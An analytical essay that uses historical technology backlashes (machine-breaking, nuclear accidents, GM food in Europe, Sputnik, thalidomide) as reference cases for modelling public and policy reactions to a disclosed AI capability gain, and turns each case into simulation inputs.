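The government sent some 13,000 troops, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, or 12,000, according to Macmillan's textbook extract *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Courts could already transport machine-breakers overseas under a law of 1721, as History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* explains, and in 1812 Parliament added the death penalty. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men after trials in York. Macmillan puts the total hanged at 60 to 70. The main wave of attacks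 was over by December 1812, with isolated incidents until 1816. EBSCO attributes this to both the suppression and a better economy, so a modeller cannot tell from this case how well repression works.

The knitting frame was already more than 200 years old in 1811, although people remember the Luddites as opponents of anything new. According to the National Archives, the workers objected to employers using machines to replace skilled people and drive down wages. The Luddites are therefore a better model of how people react when an employer uses an invention against them than of how they react to news of one. This makes them a poor model for the fictional disclosure, in which no employer has done so yet.

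The Swing riots left much better evidence. In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. The machines replaced hand threshing, which had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. The unrest spread across 45 counties, often accompanied by threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

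That gap alone does not show that machines caused riots, because farmers who bought machines may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer threshing machines, for reasons that predate any anger at the machines, and they also had fewer riots. If soil affected riots only by affecting the use of machines, the machines must have been a cause.

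The size of the machines' effect on unrest is much less certain. An ordinary statistical comparison gives about 0.4 extra incidents for each recorded machine, while the soil method gives 6.4. The ordinary figure is probably too low, because many machines never appeared in a newspaper and some farmers avoided buying one where they feared a riot. But at 6.4 incidents each, the roughly 600 recorded machines would account for some 3,800 incidents, more than the total of about 3,000. A modeller can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but would need to put a wide range around either number.

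In the same data, only about one in ten of the parishes that rioted had a recorded machine, and much else was happening at the time. The harvest had been poor, revolutions had broken out in France and Belgium, and many labourers had lost the use of common land when landowners enclosed it. Machines had a stronger effect on rioting where enclosure had gone further. Riots were also more frequent near the village where they had started, as threshold models of protest would predict.

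Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810, but the riots against threshing machines did not begin until 1830. This case does not support a scenario in which office workers riot within weeks of a capability gain, unless the gain affects people who are already close to revolt.

Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because farmhands who lost their winter income could find other work there, such as in a cotton mill. This may be the most useful finding for an AI scenario. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a system that can do most remote office work can't simply move to another office, so a general system might cause more unrest per lost job than a machine that does one task. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth applies the case to robots and concludes that governments need welfare systems that support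 the people who lose out.

The army ended the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out only 19. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the abstract of the published article omits this. The finding needs better support than an abstract. If it holds, it would be the most useful result from the episode for modelling AI, because it would mean that a movement can slow a technology down even after the army defeats it.

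Rioters in 1830 had few other ways to exert pressure, since hardly any labourers could vote and unions had been legal for only six years. The machines they attacked were also nearby, in local barns. Someone who loses a job to AI today can vote, join a union or sue, and the machine that replaced them may be in another country.

### Reactor orders that fell before the accident

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but in CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years.

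The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 is a weaker example of a warning shot than it looks, because US reactor orders had collapsed four years earlier. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would take ten years to build. A modeller who dated the collapse from March 1979 would wrongly attribute it to the accident.

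Regulation and opposition also made nuclear plants more expensive. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, dates the change to about 1970. Until then, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of building more. Afterwards costs rose, and because utilities built fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Slower growth in demand and expensive credit would have hurt the industry even under lenient rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse public opposition caused.

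Whatever that share was, it came from organised groups rather than majority opinion. Before Three Mile Island, these groups challenged individual plants before regulators and in court. In 1976, Californians voted by about two to one against a measure to restrict nuclear power, and the 69% approval dates from 1977, when orders had almost stopped. A model in which policy changes only after a majority turns against a technology would leave out these groups' effect.

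AI Impacts suggests that someone in 1978, told that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, would have expected a war or an economic collapse. Neither happened. In 1973 the government projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts acknowledges in a footnote that the dates are a little unfair, because they run from the start of one plant to the completion of another. Utilities also kept finishing plants they had already begun, so the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, to more than 110 in 1990.

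Someone modelling a backlash against AI also has to choose whether to measure its effect by new training runs or by the amount of AI in use. If a backlash stopped companies from starting new training runs, they might still finish and sell the systems already in training. People would then see more AI around them for some time, even though the backlash had succeeded by the first measure.

The comparison has other weak points, several of which AI Impacts lists itself. Researchers can work on AI from almost anywhere, and anyone can copy the resulting software, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives regulators something to control. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* added that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later, so politicians would have to give up near-term benefits. Opponents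 of nuclear power could also offer coal and gas as substitutes. Korzekwa raises a more basic problem. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most plants removes most of the danger. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a policy that prevented as large a share of AI systems would still fail.

### The same accident in different countries

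Reactions to the later accidents at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima, in Japan in 2011, varied widely between countries that had seen the same news. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and Italy had closed its last plants by 1990, while France kept building new ones. After a referendum that followed Three Mile Island, Sweden decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but its parliament dropped that plan and Swedish reactors are still running. Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed plant in 1978, before any of these accidents.

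Germany reacted fastest to Fukushima. Within days of the tsunami on 11 March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and eight of Germany's 17 never produced electricity again. About 16 days after the tsunami, her party lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens went on to lead the government. By the summer, parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis.

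When Germany turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it was returning to an earlier policy. In 2002 it had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, which Merkel's government weakened only in the autumn of 2010, against large protests. The phase-out already had a party and a movement behind it, so looking only at March 2011 would exaggerate a distant accident's power to overturn a rich country's energy policy in a week. Italy was similar. Its government was planning a return to nuclear power when the accident happened, and about 94% of those who voted in a referendum that June rejected it.

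The 2011 Fukushima accident changed less in countries that had no existing plan to phase out nuclear power. China suspended approvals for new plants and resumed them the following year. American regulators approved two new reactors in February 2012. Even Japan, where more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, began restarting its reactors in 2015 after shutting them all down for safety checks.

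In an AI scenario, the size of the incident may therefore matter less than which policies have already been proposed when it happens. If a legislature has recently debated a pause and narrowly rejected it, a facilitator could reasonably have a warning shot revive the proposal within weeks. In a country where no party has proposed a pause, the same incident should probably lead to a review instead.

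### Why Europe rejected GM food

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to help the plants resist insects or weedkiller. In the mid-1980s few Europeans had heard of the technology. By 1999, opposition had risen in nearly every European Union country.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33% | 51% | +18 points |
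| France | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 points |

*Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, which gives these figures, links the rise to three events of 1996 and 1997 that had little or nothing to do with any harm from GM food. GM crops arrived in Europe, scientists in Scotland announced they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and in March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe, and one had fed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. This gave people a reason to doubt officials who later said GM food was safe.

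The BSE explanation does not fit the table well. Britain had by far the worst outbreak and Greece had almost no cases, yet opposition rose much more in Greece. News of the disease may have damaged trust in regulators across Europe, as the theory of social amplification describes, without doing the most damage where the most cows fell ill. Alternatively, other factors may have mattered more. Newspapers became more hostile at the same time, and environmental groups stepped up their campaigns.

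Retailers responded to public opposition to GM food by dropping GM ingredients. A GM tomato paste, clearly labelled and cheaper than its rivals, had sold well in British supermarkets from 1996. In March 1998 the supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients, and by the spring of 1999 the other large European chains and manufacturers had done the same. They lost very little, since GM ingredients were only slightly cheaper and shoppers saw no other advantage in them. Medicines made with similar techniques, which plainly helped the people who took them, met far less resistance.

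Governments had begun to act before most of the shops did. Several countries banned particular GM crops in 1997, although the European Union had approved them. The Union approved its last GM product in October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block further approvals. New rules took effect in 2002, and approvals resumed in May 2004. The halt in approvals therefore lasted between about three and a half and five and a half years, depending on whether one counts from 1998 or 1999 and to 2002 or 2004. Its effects lasted much longer. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year for animal feed, which shoppers do not see.

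Americans, meanwhile, ate GM food with little protest. In 1999, George Gaskell and colleagues compared opinion in Europe and the United States and found that Americans trusted food regulators more. American regulators had also decided in 1992 that most GM food needed no special label, so many people did not know they were eating it. Both explanations are plausible, and both would have to hold in an AI scenario before a modeller used the American outcome as a guide.

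Street protest played a smaller part in the backlash against GM food than one might guess. The essay found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Small groups got newspaper coverage by occupying an office in superhero costumes or undressing at a food summit. Others destroyed experimental crops, which made research more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The protesters also had allies in power, including Green parties in several governments.

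Employers would lose far more by giving up an AI system that does office work than supermarkets lost by giving up slightly cheaper GM tomatoes, so AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the supermarket. Modellers might look for organisations that gain little from AI and could lose their reputation over it. A primary school or a children's publisher might drop AI products as readily as the supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients, which would hurt sales in those markets without slowing research.

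National rivalry is also stronger in AI. No European government feared that another country's tomatoes would give it a military advantage.

### Alarms that did not stop anything

Alarms that faded provide some of the best evidence about backlashes. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) mentions a study that found parallels between worries about AI and those at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms. The biologists had already paused some of their own experiments. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also stopped certain experiments at Harvard and MIT. It lifted the ban after about seven months, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. American regulators approved insulin made by genetically modified bacteria in 1982. GM food rests on the same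 basic science, yet using GM tomatoes instead of insulin as the reference case would lead a modeller to the opposite prediction about the same discovery.

Machine-breaking also has a counterpart of this kind. In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, and in 1964 Congress created a national commission to study it. Unemployment then fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the fear faded with almost no machine-breaking. The alarm was about expected job losses. If the company in the disclosure frightens office workers and the economy then booms, this case is a closer match than the machine-breaking of 1830.

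In other cases, alarm speeds up a technology's development. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States responded by setting up a military research agency, ARPA, in February 1958, passing the law that created the space agency NASA in July, and funding more science education from September. The effort was still growing years later, when the United States decided to send people to the Moon.

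Politicians and journalists drove much of this. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate Democratic leader, opened hearings within two months. There was no rally effect, so the case also shows that a government can race without the country first uniting behind its leader. For a scenario in which a Chinese company discloses the office-work system, Sputnik is a more natural starting point than Three Mile Island. The comparison is still imperfect, because satellites did not threaten American jobs and nobody expected them to escape their operators' control.

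### Turning a case into numbers

To use an episode in a simulation, a modeller has to reduce it to four inputs: the size of the shock (how far opinion or protest moves), the delay before policy changes, how long the change lasts, and the policy's effect on the technology.

| Case | Size of shock | Delay | Persistence | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Attacks in several counties | About a year to a death-penalty law | Main wave under two years | Punishment of protesters; no clear slowdown |
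| American nuclear power after Three Mile Island | Approval of new plants down 23 points between polls 21 months apart | None; orders had already collapsed | No new orders for almost 30 years | Plants already under construction mostly went ahead |
| German nuclear power after Fukushima | Mass protests; a state government lost | Days | 12 years, until the last reactor closed | Eight of 17 reactors closed at once, then the rest |
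| GM food in Europe | Opposition up 18 to 30 points in three countries over three years | About three years | Approvals stopped for up to five and a half years; few GM crops even in 2018 | Hardly any cultivation, but large imports |
| Sputnik | Alarm among politicians and the press | Four to 11 months | More than a decade | Faster development |

Even the predicted shift in opinion depends on which case is used. If the disclosure affected opinion as Three Mile Island did, and the accident caused the entire 23-point fall, American support for a pause in AI development could rise from 48% in September 2026 to 71% within weeks. If it followed the pattern of GM food in Britain, support would rise by half a point a month and reach 49.5% after three months, a change that a poll could barely detect.

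The effect on AI itself varies more. Suppose developers make one month of progress every month when nobody reacts. In the Luddite version, the state deals with the protesters and the pace stays the same. In the GM version, the pace stays the same for 39 months, the time from the BSE announcement to the declaration by the five governments, and then progress stops. In the German version, the pace drops by eight seventeenths in the first week, assuming progress is proportional to the computing power left on. In the Sputnik version, the pace rises by half after ten months. That increase is an invented figure, since no figure from the space race carries over to AI.

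| Reference case | Progress after 3 months | Progress after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites | 3 months | 60 months |
| GM food in Europe | 3 months | 39 months |
| German nuclear power | 1.6 months | 32 months |
| Sputnik | 3 months | 85 months |

Over five years, the choice of case changes the result by a factor of more than two and a half. During a sudden gain that is over in three months, the choice makes no difference unless the modeller picks Germany. The dating of a case also matters, since the GM version stops after 31 months instead of 39 if the halt on GM food began with the last approval in October 1998.

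Averaging the four results gives 54 months of progress in five years, which looks like a mild slowdown, but none of the four episodes was one. It would be better to run the versions separately and state the conditions under which each applies. The German version requires a policy that is ready to go, the GM version requires sellers who lose little by giving up the technology, and the Sputnik version requires a frightening rival. A facilitator can then check which of these conditions the players have created.

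### The backlashes nobody wrote about

All these episodes are in the literature because something memorable happened, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 technologies have alarmed the public, ten of them ended up under lasting restrictions, and historians wrote about all ten but only ten of the other 90. Someone collecting cases from their books would find 20, half of which ended in restriction, although the true rate is one in ten.

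AI Impacts' choice of cases adds to this bias. Its project on "technological temptations" looks for technologies that people had strong reasons to develop but held back from, such as nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and trials that infect volunteers with a disease. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, as intended, but not how often it happens. AI Impacts concedes that most technologies face no ban but replies that most are also not as frightening as AI. That is fair, so the right comparison is with other frightening technologies, including those that went ahead. Nuclear weapons are one, and AI Impacts calls the evidence on them mixed. About ten countries have them, far fewer than could have built them. Biological weapons are another, which the Soviet Union developed despite signing a treaty against them.

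The sceptics Wilson meets have the opposite bias, because they remember warnings of disasters that never happened. Some never happened because people acted on the warnings. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that would have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

Writers on AI also overlook cases that do not look like backlashes. A reader of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* suggested drug development, because its regulators control research as well as products, and anyone who wants to make AI safe during training would have to do the same. Drugs also provide an example of a law that passed unusually quickly after a scare, although, as in Germany in 2011, the proposal already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten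 US rules for drug companies since 1959. In July 1962 a newspaper reported how narrowly Americans had avoided thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy signed a stronger version of Kefauver's bill less than three months later.

Caprettini and Voth avoided the selection problem by including every parish for which they had data, and 86% of those had no riot. A researcher could treat technologies the same way by listing everything new that the main newspapers described as a danger in 1955, 1975 and 1995, then recording what had become of each item 20 years later. The list would have to come from newspapers of the time so that hindsight didn't affect which items were included. Many of the items would probably be things that people now use every day without fear.
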